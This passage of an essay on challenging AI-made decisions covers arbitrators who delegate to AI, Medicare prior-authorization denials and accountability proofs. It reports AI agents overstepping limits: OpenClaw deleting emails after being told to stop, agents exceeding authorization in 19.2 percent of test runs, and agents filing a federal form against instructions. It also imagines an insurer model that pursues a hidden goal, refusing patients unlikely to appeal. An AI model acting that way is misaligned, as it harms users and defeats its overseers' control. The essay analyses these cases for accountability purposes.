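John LaPaglia, a video game customer, went to arbitration against Valve, which runs the Steam game store, claiming that he had paid about $3,267 too much because Valve broke competition law. He lost, and in April 2025 he asked a federal court to set aside the award. He argued, among other things, that the arbitrator had exceeded his powers by leaving the decision to AI, although the contract promised "a neutral arbitrator" and a written statement of reasons.

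LaPaglia's evidence was weak. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025) quotes the filings. He pointed to unsourced statements in the award that neither side had raised, including one about horror elements in the children's game Roblox. A law clerk then asked ChatGPT whether a person or an AI had written the passage, and it answered that the style suggested an AI. Valve replied that this was his only evidence.

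No federal judge ruled on the argument. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California dismissed *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* (2025) in December because LaPaglia had not shown that more than $75,000 was at stake, as required for the court to hear the case. According to Valve, a Washington state court had already confirmed the award in June.

Four months later, a judge of the Superior Court of Quebec accepted a similar argument in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026). A care provider in Montreal had claimed an estimated C$1.225 million from a public health body, and the arbitrator had rejected the claim because the provider missed a 90-day deadline for giving notice. All the legal authorities he relied on for this conclusion were fictitious. The judge held that he could not set aside the award for a legal error,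 because courts leave the merits to arbitrators. But he inferred from the invented citations that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and failed to check the result, and he set aside the award for that reason.

The arbitrator gave a different account. According to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026), he told a trade publication that he had written the award himself and then asked an AI tool to add supporting authorities, which he did not verify. If so, the tool supplied some of the reasons but not the conclusion. The judge considered giving reasons part of deciding, since people often discover that a first impression is wrong only when they try to justify it. The judge did not decide whether a more limited use of AI would matter.

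The rules on delegation also vary. In France only a natural person may act as an arbitrator. The American Arbitration Association offers an AI arbitrator if the parties consent and a human reviews the result. Consent seems the better test for a private dispute, because the arbitrator's power comes from the parties.

The fictitious citations made the delegation in Quebec fairly easy to prove, but a better AI system would leave no such evidence. An arbitrator who signs a model's well-argued award without reading it has delegated far more than one who adds bad footnotes, and the parties are much less likely to find out. Delegation may therefore become harder to use as a ground of challenge as AI improves, unless decision-makers have to record how they used AI.

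### AI agents that exceed their permissions

An AI agent, which acts on someone's behalf, can also exceed its authority by ignoring its user's limits. In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked the agent OpenClaw to suggest which of her emails to delete and to do nothing until she told it to. It began deleting emails and continued after she told it to stop. The instruction to wait had apparently dropped out of the agent's working memory, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026).

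*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) reports 6,864 test runs with 24 combinations of models and supporting software. According to SmarterArticles, the agents exceeded their users' authorization in 19.2 percent of the runs. The researchers point out that an agent can do this without causing harm, so a test that checks only for harm would score such a run as safe. Similarly, a decision made without authority is legally defective even if it is a good one.

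*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies delegation failures that users have experienced. In 498 cases the agent did things outside the intended task, and in 276 it took a consequential or hard-to-reverse action without asking. In another 42 it went too far in delegating to other agents, for instance by giving them excessive permissions. Such delegation could make it very hard to establish who authorized what. Incidents have also involved governments. *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure that its agents had submitted a federal form against instructions.

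Showing that an agent exceeded its permissions does not always undo its actions. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Agentic AI Part II* explains two relevant doctrines. Under apparent authority, a business may be bound by its agent's act if the business's own conduct led an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent had permission. Under ratification, a business that knows its agent overstepped but keeps what it gained may lose the right to deny giving permission. Payment law can be stricter. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that one US law presumes a consumer authorized a transfer if she gave the agent her credentials to make payments, even if the agent did something she never intended.

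These doctrines mostly protect outsiders who relied on the agent, which is reasonable when someone has sold goods in good faith. They help Aisha less. If the bank's agent sends her a refusal that only a loan officer may issue, she can prove the breach from the agent's list of permissions, but the bank may be able to adopt the refusal afterwards. A public body usually has less freedom to do this, because a statute fixes its powers.

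Operators can make such breaches rarer and easier to check by enforcing limits in software. If the limit is only an instruction, a reviewer has to work out what the instruction meant and whether the agent followed it. If the agent has no access to the function that sends refusals, it can't send one, and a reviewer can check the access log to see whether anyone gave it access.

### Scope and "intended purpose"

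The European Union's AI Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, including the specific context and conditions of use. The provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation are the evidence of that purpose. Under the Act, organisations that deploy high-risk systems, which include many used in lending, hiring and public benefits, must follow the provider's instructions. A reviewer can therefore compare what the provider wrote with what the organisation did. If the instructions limit a model to car loans, the bank should not be using it for Aisha's mortgage.

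Such limits matter because the same system can work well for one group and badly for another. Suppose a tool flags 80 percent of the people who would default on a loan and 10 percent of those who would repay. A bank tests it on a group in which 20 percent of borrowers default, then uses it on a group in which 5 percent do.

| | Group in the test | New group |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
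| Would default | 200 | 50 |
| Would default, and the tool flags them | 160 | 40 |
| Would repay, but the tool flags them | 80 | 95 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 33% | 70% |

Most of the flags in the new group are wrong, even though these invented figures assume that the tool detects defaulters as well there as in the original group. In practice it might do worse. Nobody has to examine the tool's reasoning to see the problem, because the bank's test records show which group the bank tested it on.

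Proving that a system was used outside its scope doesn't always invalidate the decision. The Wisconsin Supreme Court required warnings that, among other things, the COMPAS risk score was meant for decisions on treatment, supervision and parole, not sentencing, and that nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population. The court still let judges consider the score at sentencing. The AI Act doesn't automatically cancel an out-of-scope decision either. People can complain to the authority that enforces the Act, but whether they can have the decision set aside depends largely on other law.

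The provider also writes the purpose, and a vague one gives little protection. If the stated purpose is "supporting credit decisions", almost any loan is within scope. General-purpose language models are an extreme case, because people can use them for nearly anything. The Act partly addresses this problem by shifting responsibility. An employer that uses a general chatbot to rank job applicants can become the provider of a high-risk system and take on the provider's duties, including documenting what the system is for.

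### The breath tests in *State v. Cassidy*

Police in New Jersey used a machine called the Alcotest to measure alcohol in drivers' breath. In 2008 the state's Supreme Court accepted its results as evidence of drunk driving, but required recalibration every six months. To recalibrate the machine, a technician exposes it to vapour from a heated solution with a known amount of alcohol. A warmer solution gives off more alcohol, so the technician has to check its temperature with a thermometer traceable to the standards of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US measurement agency.

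If the solution is even one degree Celsius too cool, the vapour contains about 6.5 percent less alcohol than the technician thinks, and the machine will afterwards read too high. A driver with a true level of 0.076 could then get a reading of about 0.081, just over the legal limit of 0.08.

Marc Dennis, a police sergeant, calibrated Alcotest breath-testing machines in five counties. Prosecutors charged him in 2016 with skipping the thermometer check and falsely certifying that he had followed the procedure. The attorney general's office then reported that his machines had tested 20,667 people. One of them, Eileen Cassidy, had pleaded guilty based solely on her Alcotest result, according to Justia's *New Jersey v. Cassidy*.

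In November 2018 the Supreme Court of New Jersey ruled in one driver's case that results from Alcotest breath-testing machines calibrated without the proper thermometer were inadmissible. Nobody had to dispute how the Alcotest infers a person's alcohol level or prove that a particular reading was wrong. This rule is much more generous to drivers than one that requires proof of a material error. It makes sense because a driver could not have proved such an error after her breath was gone, when nobody had recorded the temperature properly.

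The ruling did not automatically clear anyone's record. More than 13,000 of the cases had ended in a finding of guilt, according to an order of the Supreme Court of New Jersey (2019). The New Jersey Office of the Attorney General said people who thought they were entitled to relief could petition the court that had convicted them. In August 2024, almost six years after the ruling, the justices were still dealing with its consequences in *State v. Thomas Zingis* (2024).

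A court could treat an AI system the same way. If a bank must test its model's accuracy every year and has skipped the test, a reviewer could disregard the model's scores without examining how it produces them. But this works only if someone has made the test compulsory, as the New Jersey court did in 2008. The drivers also could not have discovered the defect themselves, because the sergeant had certified that everything was in order.

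### Proving which rule the operator applied

Cryptography offers a kind of certificate that is much harder to falsify. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, proposed that an operator commit to a rule in advance and later prove that it applied that rule, without revealing it. In Aisha's case this could work as follows:

1. The bank fixes its rule $f$, meaning the model and the threshold. It picks a long random number $r$ and publishes $c = H(f, r)$, where $H$ is a hash function that turns any file into a short code. Nobody can work out the rule from the code, and the bank can't find a different rule that produces the same code.
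2. The bank applies the rule to Aisha's data $x$, gets the decision $y$, and sends her both.
3. It also sends her a proof that it knows some $f$ and $r$ for which $H(f, r) = c$ and $f(x) = y$.
4. Aisha's lawyer or a regulator checks the proof with publicly available software.

The proof in step 3 is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. In a standard illustration, a colour-blind man has a red ball and a green ball that look identical to him. He hides them behind his back, chooses whether to swap them, and shows them again. After each round, a woman who can see the colours tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. Her correct answers convince him that the colours differ, but he never learns which ball is red.

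*Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning*, a talk abstract from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, explains that an operator can use such proofs to build a log that shows the public it made every decision under the same policy. With this log, the bank could not quietly apply a stricter threshold to Aisha. It could also prove that a re-run on her corrected data used the same model as the original decision, which she would otherwise have to take on trust.

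However, a decision can pass the check even if the rule is bad or the data is false, as long as the operator applies the rule consistently. Robodebt divided everyone's annual income by 26, so its proofs would have passed. Equifax's proofs would have failed as soon as its faulty code went live if the company had committed to its old code, but they would have passed if it had routinely committed to each update.

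An operator can also prove that a system has a specific property that holds for every input. Kroll and colleagues call such properties invariants in Balkinization's *Accountable Algorithms* (2016). A bank might prove, for example, that paying off a debt never lowers an applicant's score. Such a proof concerns the rule itself, so it can be more useful to Aisha than proof of consistency, though someone has to choose the right property first.

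The computation needed for a proof depends mainly on the size of the model. It is manageable for a simple credit scorecard, but a proof for a language model has to cover billions of arithmetic steps. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reported that one run of a model with 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) could be proved in under 15 minutes. That delay might be acceptable for a mortgage, and newer methods are probably faster. But the leading models are much larger, and an agent may call its model many times in a single case. At 15 minutes each, 1,000 calls would take more than ten days to prove on the same equipment.

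Proving how a company trained its model is harder than proving what the finished model did. Research described by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute had managed to prove training only for logistic regression, the simple scoring method mentioned earlier. If the model's answers vary randomly, the bank has to commit to its random numbers as well, or it could repeat the run until it got the answer it wanted.

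For now, a bank with a large model could publish only the commitment, which takes almost no computation. A regulator that re-ran Aisha's application could then check the bank's model against the commitment, so the bank could not switch models after she complained.

### When a new decision can be different

When a court quashes a decision, the decision loses its legal effect, and someone usually has to decide the matter again. The Quebec judge, for example, gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator.

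The care provider in that case may well lose again, because the 90-day deadline is still in the contract and the judge noted that courts have upheld similar notice requirements. But it has a real chance, because the new arbitrator has to consider the question afresh and the judgment mentions another dispute in which an arbitrator reached a different conclusion on the same issue.

If the decision-maker is a model, making the decision again may change nothing. Suppose Aisha proves that the broker's software had no authority to refuse her. The bank gives her file to a loan officer, who sees an estimate of 0.73 and a threshold of 0.80 and signs the same refusal. Although the officer could disagree with the model, the proposal's own reasoning implies that they shouldn't, because weaker reviewers should not replace a better system's judgment with their own. A successful challenge to authority will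 therefore often leave the outcome unchanged, unless the law requires the officer to consider something that the model did not.

| Successful ground | What has to change | When the result can differ | When the win is empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of authority | The right person or body decides | That person has discretion and uses it | That person signs the same output |
| Use out of scope | The operator finds another method, or tests the system for this use | The system works badly outside its approved use | Tests confirm that it works there too |
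| Faulty procedure | The operator carries out the missing step | The step brings in new evidence or changes the system's output | The step can't affect the decision |

Scope is probably the most valuable of these grounds, because the operator can't fix the problem by running the same system again. In the lending example, 70 percent of the people the tool flagged in the new group would have repaid, so a suitable method could reverse many of those refusals.

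The value of a procedural win varies more. Recalibrating a model can change its estimates, and a hearing can bring out facts that were missing from the file. But a win based on a missing public notice, like the one in Arkansas, may change nothing. Cassidy was in a much better position because nobody can repeat a breath test years later, and her conviction rested on nothing else. If an officer had also seen her swerving, prosecutors might still have had a case. A bank rarely lacks evidence, because it still has the applicant's file.

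Some courts refuse a remedy if the defect made no difference. In England, a party challenging an arbitral award for a serious irregularity must show that the arbitrator might well have decided differently without it, as Mayer Brown explains. English courts reviewing public bodies must also usually refuse a remedy if the outcome would very probably have been much the same. A court has to estimate what a human decision-maker would have done, but an AI system's operator can run the model again and produce the same answer. A procedural challenge could therefore be harder to win against an AI system than against an official, unless the missing step would have given the system new information.

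A procedural win can help a claimant even if the agency later reaches the same decision. She may keep her benefits while the agency starts again, and her circumstances may improve in the meantime. The burden of repeating decisions also gives operators a reason to follow the rules, especially if one skipped check can undermine 20,667 results.

Reviewers can make a second decision more meaningful by setting conditions, such as a different official, a deadline, and a chance for the person to submit new evidence. They could also require the operator to record what it did differently the second time. Without such conditions, Aisha's bank could comply by having a loan officer sign the old refusal.

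## How much protection remains when reviewers cannot follow the reasoning

Many people who receive a wrong decision never challenge it, and some who do are challenging an error that the checkable grounds don't cover. A rough estimate of the protection that the proposal offers has to include both groups. If protection means the share of wrong decisions that someone eventually puts right, then

$$\text{protection} = s \times a \times r$$

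- $s$ is the checkable share: the share of wrong decisions that a checkable defect caused
- $a$ is the dispute rate: the share of those decisions that people dispute
- $r$ is the correction rate: the share of those disputes that end with the right decision

Suppose a bank wrongly refuses 1,000 people, and checkable defects caused 40 percent of the refusals. If a quarter of those 400 people complain and the bank corrects half of their cases, complaints protect 50 people, or 5 percent of those wrongly refused.

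These values are illustrative. Better notices and simpler forms could raise the dispute rate, and the correction rate can change quickly, as the credit bureaus' relief rates did. But the share of errors that are checkable limits how many refusals can be corrected. Even if everyone with a checkable error complained and won, the bank would correct only 400 of the 1,000 refusals.

The formula counts only wrong outcomes, so it leaves out refusals that were improper but right, such as one that software issued without authority to someone who would have defaulted. People refused in this way may still deserve a new decision.

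### What a more capable model does to the estimate

Suppose bad data caused all 400 checkable errors and bad judgment caused the other 600. If the bank buys a model that predicts repayment much better but still uses the file's data without checking it, judgment errors might fall to 60 while the 400 data errors remain. The checkable share of errors would rise to 87 percent (400 / 460).

The bank might instead get a model that catches most bad data before deciding but is no better at judging people. With 40 data errors and 600 judgment errors left, the checkable share of errors would fall to about 6 percent (40 / 640). Throughout the table, the dispute rate is 25 percent and the correction rate is 50 percent.

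| | Data errors | Judgment errors | Checkable share | Corrected | Protection | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 400 | 600 | 40% | 50 | 5% | 950 |
| Better judgment | 400 | 60 | 87% | 50 | 11% | 410 |
| Better at catching bad data | 40 | 600 | 6% | 5 | 0.8% | 635 |
| Better at both | 40 | 60 | 40% | 5 | 5% | 95 |

Protection more than doubles when the model's judgment improves, but the right to contest still helps the same 50 people, and the rest of the improvement comes from the model. The model that catches bad data leaves far fewer people with a wrong answer than the original did, even though protection falls to almost nothing. A low percentage therefore means that someone who still gets a wrong answer will rarely have a ground for challenging it, but not necessarily that people are worse off.

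The dispute and correction rates would probably change too. A re-run on corrected data is more reliable when the model has better judgment, which should raise the correction rate. But if the model catches most bad data, people may check their files, find nothing wrong and stop looking, so the few remaining errors could go unnoticed.

Defects of authority, scope and procedure depend mostly on the operator. A bank can use an excellent model for a purpose that nobody approved, so these defects will not necessarily become rarer as models improve.

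### Which errors capable systems still make

Some recent evidence suggests that capable models still misread images. *HumanSightBench* (2026) reports consistent weaknesses on 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, including counting and reading text in images. The researchers filtered out ambiguous questions and checked the answers so that errors would mostly reflect failures of perception rather than misunderstandings of the task.

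*TuringSpace* (2026) tested models on interactive CAPTCHAs. In 152 of 380 failures, the model failed mainly because it misjudged the size, distance or position of something in a flat picture. For example, a model asked to rank glasses by how much water they held put the nearest one first because it looked largest.

*TuringSpace* also sorts errors in a way that resembles the proposal. It counts a failure as a perception error if the model's first decisive mistake was misreading a screenshot, and as a reasoning error if the model read the scene correctly but drew the wrong conclusion. One of the researchers relabelled all 380 failures independently of the original labels, and the two sets agreed in 90.3 percent of cases. Reviewers can therefore separate input errors from reasoning errors fairly consistently, at least with a full record of what the model saw and did, which Aisha wouldn't have.

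If misjudging a picture counted as wrong data, the 152 failures in *TuringSpace* would put the checkable share there at 40 percent or more. But CAPTCHAs are meant to be hard for machines, and solving one is different from assessing a mortgage application. The results are most relevant to systems that read scanned payslips or medical images. Even then, a reviewer can catch a misreading only if the system records what it extracted from them.

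A stronger reason to expect data errors to persist is that a model, however intelligent, cannot discover a fact that nobody recorded. If Aisha's car lender never reported her last payment, a model with access only to her credit file has nothing to check the loan entry against.

There is also evidence for the other scenario, in which the system removes most data errors itself. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, by HHS OIG, the inspector general of the US health department, examined requests for care that private insurers had refused. The insurers said that some requests lacked documentation, but HHS OIG's physicians found that the existing medical records were sufficient. A system that read the whole record carefully could have avoided those errors. HMRC's payroll check, which cleared thousands of child benefit claimants, is a simpler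 example of using one record to correct another.

Capable systems will probably make fewer checkable errors and fewer errors of judgment, so the checkable share could rise or fall. A system can find a data error itself only if the error conflicts with another record it can see. The data errors that remain will more often be ones that only the affected person knows about. A right to correct the record would then help fewer people, but it would be the only way to help them.

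### Errors that no checkable ground reaches

The simplest error that a challenge to inputs, data or authority cannot address is a bad inference from an accurate record. Huang and Grote describe people who do not fit the patterns a model has learned. Suppose a bank's model has learned that people who change jobs every year often default. A nurse who takes one-year contracts, and has never been out of work between them, may be very likely to repay. Her job history is accurate and the bank followed its rules, so she has no basis for a challenge on these grounds.

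A system can also accurately predict the wrong thing. Organisations often find it hard to measure what they care about, so they train the model on something easier to measure. Huang and Grote mention using health costs to stand in for health needs. Suppose two equally sick people apply for extra care. One had $8,000 of treatment last year, and the other had $3,000 because she couldn't get appointments. A model may correctly predict lower costs for the second person and therefore rank her as less needy. Even a perfectly accurate model would do this, because the mistake is in the choice of what to predict.

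Bias can enter through proxies, which are facts that correlate with something the decision-maker isn't supposed to use. In highly segregated areas, a postcode can reveal a person's likely race. A bank that deletes race from its files may still treat applicants differently by race, even though every address is correct. If the law forbids such indirect discrimination, the bank has broken a rule. But an applicant's own file would look normal, so she would usually need other people's results to prove it.

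Huang and Grote point out that a model can perform similarly across groups and still discriminate against one person. It can also discriminate through a combination of traits. For example, changing only a candidate's race or only her sex might make no difference, while changing both would get her an interview. With 10 traits, there are 1,023 combinations to check ($2^{10} - 1$), even if each trait has only one alternative.

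The most serious possibility is that the system pursues something other than its task. Suppose an insurer uses a model to decide which treatments are medically necessary, but trains it partly on how much money each decision saves. The model might learn to refuse borderline requests more often when the patient is unlikely to appeal. Each refusal would cite accurate records and a plausible medical reason. The insurer might not know this was happening, and a reviewer who looked at one case at a time would probably never notice.

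A reviewer would have to examine such a model's judgment to show that it saves money by refusing people who won't appeal. Only then could the reviewer argue that it is being used out of scope, because nobody approved it for that purpose. A more capable system could also be better at choosing refusals that look defensible. Errors of this kind may not be random and may not shrink as the system improves, which makes the gap in the proposal more worrying than the nurse's case alone suggests.

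### England's 2020 exam grades

When England cancelled exams in 2020, it calculated grades with a model that relied heavily on each school's past results. These grades show how an unfair result can pass a check of the data and the procedure. Huang and Grote cite them as another case of a poor target, since a school's record is not the best predictor of a student's own performance.

Suppose nobody at a school has got an A in physics for three years. The model gives this year's class roughly the same spread of grades as earlier classes, and assigns them in the order the school ranked its students. The best student would have earned an A in the exam, but she gets a B. The school's past results are accurate, the ranking is right, and the exam board has applied its formula correctly. The original grounds of appeal were largely about data and process, so they would not have helped her.

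Nearly 40 percent of A-level grades came out lower than the schools had estimated. Many of those reductions were probably fair, because schools tend to predict generous grades. Nobody knows how many students would have done better in the exam they never sat, so we can't calculate what share of the wrong grades was checkable. But the students' main complaint was about the model itself.

Four days after the A-level results came out, the government abandoned the calculated grades and let students have their school's estimate if it was higher. This helped the physics student, but it must also have raised the grades of many students whose schools had been too optimistic. The remedy was crude, but it worked quickly because it replaced the model's judgment for everyone without requiring each student to prove an error.

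The comparison with advanced AI is imperfect in two ways. Teachers knew things about their students that the model did not, so there was more reason to let them prevail than in the calculation with a 95 percent accurate system and an 80 percent accurate reviewer. The model was also simple enough that critics could explain exactly why a bright student at a weak school would lose out. If a much more complex model had produced the same grades, students would have had the same narrow appeals and a much weaker public argument.

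### Appeals in Medicare Advantage

Medicare is the US public health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some disabled people. In Medicare Advantage, private insurers provide this coverage for a fixed monthly payment per member. Doctors need the insurer's approval before giving some treatments (prior authorization). The insurer often decides whether the treatment is medically necessary, and patients can appeal that judgment itself. These appeals are a useful measure of what people might lose if they could challenge only the record and the process.

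Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million prior authorization requests in 2024, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research organisation KFF. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5 percent of the refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 percent of those. That comes to about 380,000 reversals, or 9 percent of all refusals.

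KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) has the latest figures. In 2025, the largest Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 67 percent of the refusals that people appealed. This figure covers only six insurers and excludes urgent requests, so it doesn't show that the rate fell.

KFF also reports lower rates for private plans in Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes (47 percent), and for plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace (43 percent). If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own refusal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, which does not happen with the other two kinds of plan. The inspector general has suggested that this automatic review may encourage insurers to look more carefully at the first appeal. If so, it can raise the correction rate even in cases that never reach the independent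 reviewer.

These figures don't show how many reversals depended on medical judgment and how many on missing documents, because insurers don't have to report their reasons. KFF considers both explanations possible. HHS OIG found examples of both in its earlier review. Some insurers had applied their own clinical criteria, which went beyond Medicare's coverage rules, and others had asked for documents they didn't need.

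The table shows how much depends on the answer. It applies three invented shares to the 380,000 reversals in 2024.

| Share of reversals that turned on medical judgment | Reversals lost if patients could not challenge the judgment | Remaining reversals as a share of all refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76,000 | 7.4% |
| 50% | 190,000 | 4.6% |
| 80% | 304,000 | 1.9% |

These numbers rest on the assumption that patients could still win by completing a file. The proposal's ground of wrong data doesn't clearly allow this, since a file with a missing scan may contain nothing false. Under a strict reading, patients would therefore win even fewer reversals. Treating a missing document as a data error would easily fix this, and there is no good reason against it.

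The insurers' own criteria are also hard to classify, because when the inspector general reviewed those refusals, Medicare's guidance was too vague to establish whether insurers could use stricter criteria. Since 2024, insurers have had to follow traditional Medicare's criteria and may not be more restrictive. A patient can now argue that an insurer applied the wrong rule, where previously she might have had to dispute its medical opinion. Clearer rules can therefore turn some disputes about judgment into ones that can be checked. *AI-Generated Denials* (Ziegler, 2026) argues that these insurers' use of AI has made coverage decisions less accurate and more opaque, and that the government should demand more information from them. A good first step would be to require insurers to give a reason for each reversal.

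Reversal rates are even higher for skilled nursing facilities, where people recover after a hospital stay. In June 2024, 19 insurers refused 12 percent of requests for admission, according to HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*. Patients and their doctors appealed 18 percent of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 95 percent of those.

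Of every 100 refusals, insurers reversed about 17 on appeal, and people did not appeal 82. If 95 percent of the unappealed refusals were also wrong, 78 wrong refusals stood, and appeals corrected only 18 percent of all wrong refusals. But people with strong cases are presumably more likely to appeal. If only a quarter of the unappealed refusals were wrong, appeals corrected about 45 percent. Either way, most wrong refusals probably went uncorrected, although almost everyone who appealed won.

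Winning an appeal also took time. The Medicare Rights Center's *Medicare Advantage Plans Often Inappropriately Deny Access to Skilled Nursing Care* reports that people waited about six days for a decision, and 17 percent waited 10 days or more. Many of them would have spent that time in a hospital bed. The formula overstates protection by counting such cases as corrected.

One contractor, naviHealth, handled half of the requests for nursing care, and insurers reversed 97 percent of its refusals on appeal. The Medicare Rights Center quotes the health news site STAT, which reported that naviHealth uses AI to examine people's care needs. The high reversal rate is not enough to conclude that the AI was at fault, because other contractors and the insurers' own staff also had very high rates.

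The Medicare figures don't show that reviewers can outperform a superhuman system. The people who decide appeals are probably at least as well qualified as those who made the first decision, and they may have new documents. Insurers also save money when they refuse care, so it may suit them to refuse hastily and have the decision reversed for the few patients who appeal. If the system were more accurate and insurers had a better incentive, far fewer appeals would deserve to succeed. But with the systems in use today, patients could easily lose more than 100,000 reversals a year if they could not challenge the medical judgment.

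### Medicare's trial of AI review

In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, extended prior authorization to more treatments in traditional Medicare. Its pilot programme, WISeR, operates in six states and covers 13 services, including nerve stimulators and steroid injections for back pain. Private technology companies review the requests with the help of AI.

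WISeR leaves the medical judgment open to challenge. Under the rules in CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, a human clinician must review every refusal. A doctor can resubmit a request any number of times and discuss with a reviewer whether the treatment is necessary. The formal appeal comes later and concerns an unpaid claim, so someone has to provide the treatment first without knowing whether Medicare will pay.

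Many of the early problems were more basic. In *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, Hanson (2026) describes letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies in the first three months. The New Jersey company had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for up to 23 days, although it was supposed to decide within three. The Arizona company had sent no decision letters at all. CMS asked the Washington company about blank or incomplete letters and about its pattern of refusals. Two companies replied in writing and largely blamed the rushed start.

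Any reviewer could confirm these procedural defects. But a patient who receives a blank letter, or no letter at all, has little to show a reviewer. A broad right to dispute the judgment therefore doesn't make up for faulty procedure.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded in May that the document launching WISeR in effect transferred decision-making authority over some claims to the companies, and that CMS should have submitted the document to Congress before it took effect. Congress has nevertheless left the programme running.

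The companies' pay is also a concern. They receive a share of the savings from their reviews, and CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* confirms that they can earn money when they refuse a request. They lose the payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. Suppose a company earns $100 from a refusal that stands. If people appealed and won as often as they did in Medicare Advantage in 2024, the company would keep about $91 on average, compared with the full $100 from a patient who was certain not to appeal.

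CMS also audits the companies' decisions, pays them less when quality is poor and can remove them from the programme. The digital-rights group EFF, which sued for the programme's records, found that low quality scores reduce payments by only 5 to 10 percent. That seems a weak deterrent, and the risk of removal may matter more.

EFF also reports that two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in three months, and that one of them refused more than it approved. CMS chose the services because it considered them prone to waste and fraud, so a high refusal rate alone doesn't prove that the decisions were wrong. There is some evidence of harm from delay. Hanson reports that hospitals in Washington were waiting four to eight weeks for approval of procedures that they used to complete in about two. These figures come from a survey of 16 hospitals in *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior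 Authorization Requirement*, published by the office of Senator Cantwell, who opposes the programme.

WISeR may be weaker evidence about AI than its critics assume. *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans*, published by Think Global Health, cites an unnamed engineer who said that the software was not very different from older text-analysis tools and that CMS employees made the final decisions. This single anonymous account conflicts with the public description of the companies' role. The uncertainty matters because a patient who doesn't know who decided her case, or how, cannot easily check whether they had the authority to do so.

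### Whether a clean file is enough

So far the estimate has counted only corrected outcomes. Some philosophers argue that decision-makers also owe people reasons, even when the outcome is right. A patient who is denied treatment in a letter that gives no reasons has a complaint even if the treatment was unnecessary.

In 2022, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defended a right to explanation based on what she calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to understand decisions well enough to stand up for one's own interests. According to Huang and Grote, she considers the ability to contest a decision central to this. Under the proposal, Aisha can confirm that her income and debts are correct and learn that her estimate was 0.73. But she still doesn't know which facts about her led to that number, so she can't argue against it or decide sensibly whether to accept it.

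The philosopher Seth Lazar is more concerned with power. Huang and Grote cite his work for the worry that opaque models can make it unclear whether public institutions are using their power legitimately. On this view, institutions owe reasons partly to the public. If a welfare agency stops thousands of payments, citizens, including those who never received a payment, need to be able to judge whether its grounds are acceptable, and correcting individual files does not enable them to do so.

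Defenders of the proposal can reply that reviewing reasoning one doesn't understand gives only the appearance of protection. If nobody can follow the model, a hearing about its reasons is really about someone's explanation of them. The reviewer may uphold a refusal because the explanation sounds sensible, and the refusal then looks as if someone had examined it. Review by WISeR's human clinicians could have the same problem if they mostly accept what the software recommends.

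True explanations can mislead too, because the bank can choose which of several possible changes to tell Aisha about. It might mention her short time in her job and leave out her postcode. Huang and Grote call this risk "explanation hacking", a term they take from Emily Sullivan and Atoosa Kasirzadeh. They also report the view that laypeople usually lack the statistical and specialist knowledge to interpret explanations of algorithms. They compare public trust in the reliability of the model as a whole to public trust in science, where people rely on institutions to make sure that competent experts have done the checking.

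Other critics think that a right to explanation holds algorithms to a higher standard than people, since a loan officer who refuses Aisha may also give a reason that isn't his real one. He may, but that's a fairly weak argument for accepting no reasons from a machine. His stated reason at least commits him to something, so Aisha can object if he approved someone else in the same position.

The reply is convincing on one point. If nobody can follow the model's reasoning, no official can honestly explain why Aisha's estimate is 0.73 and not 0.80. Requiring an explanation anyway would encourage the bank to invent one. But much of what people want explained was decided by the bank's managers, who chose to predict repayment, set the threshold at 0.80 and allowed the model to use postcodes. They can give their reasons, and anyone can assess those reasons without understanding the model.

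The law could require operators to publish those reasons and include the relevant ones in every refusal. A missing or blank explanation would then be a procedural defect, which the proposal already lets people challenge. A bad reason would be harder to deal with, because Aisha couldn't challenge the bank's policy. But she could complain to a regulator or the press, or organise with other applicants. England's students had no ground of appeal against the use of their schools' past results either, but they knew about the rule and could argue publicly that it was unfair.

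## Testing a judgment without following its reasoning

Reviewers can sometimes establish that an answer is right without understanding how it was found. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI model. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) points out that there was no paper, only code for a proof-checking program called Lean. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the code was 17 million lines long and that written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. By the next day, volunteers had confirmed that the proof was correct.

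Nobody can confirm Aisha's refusal this way. But some weaker tests that also check a system's answers instead of its reasoning can catch errors of judgment that the five checkable grounds miss.

### What a proof checker can certify

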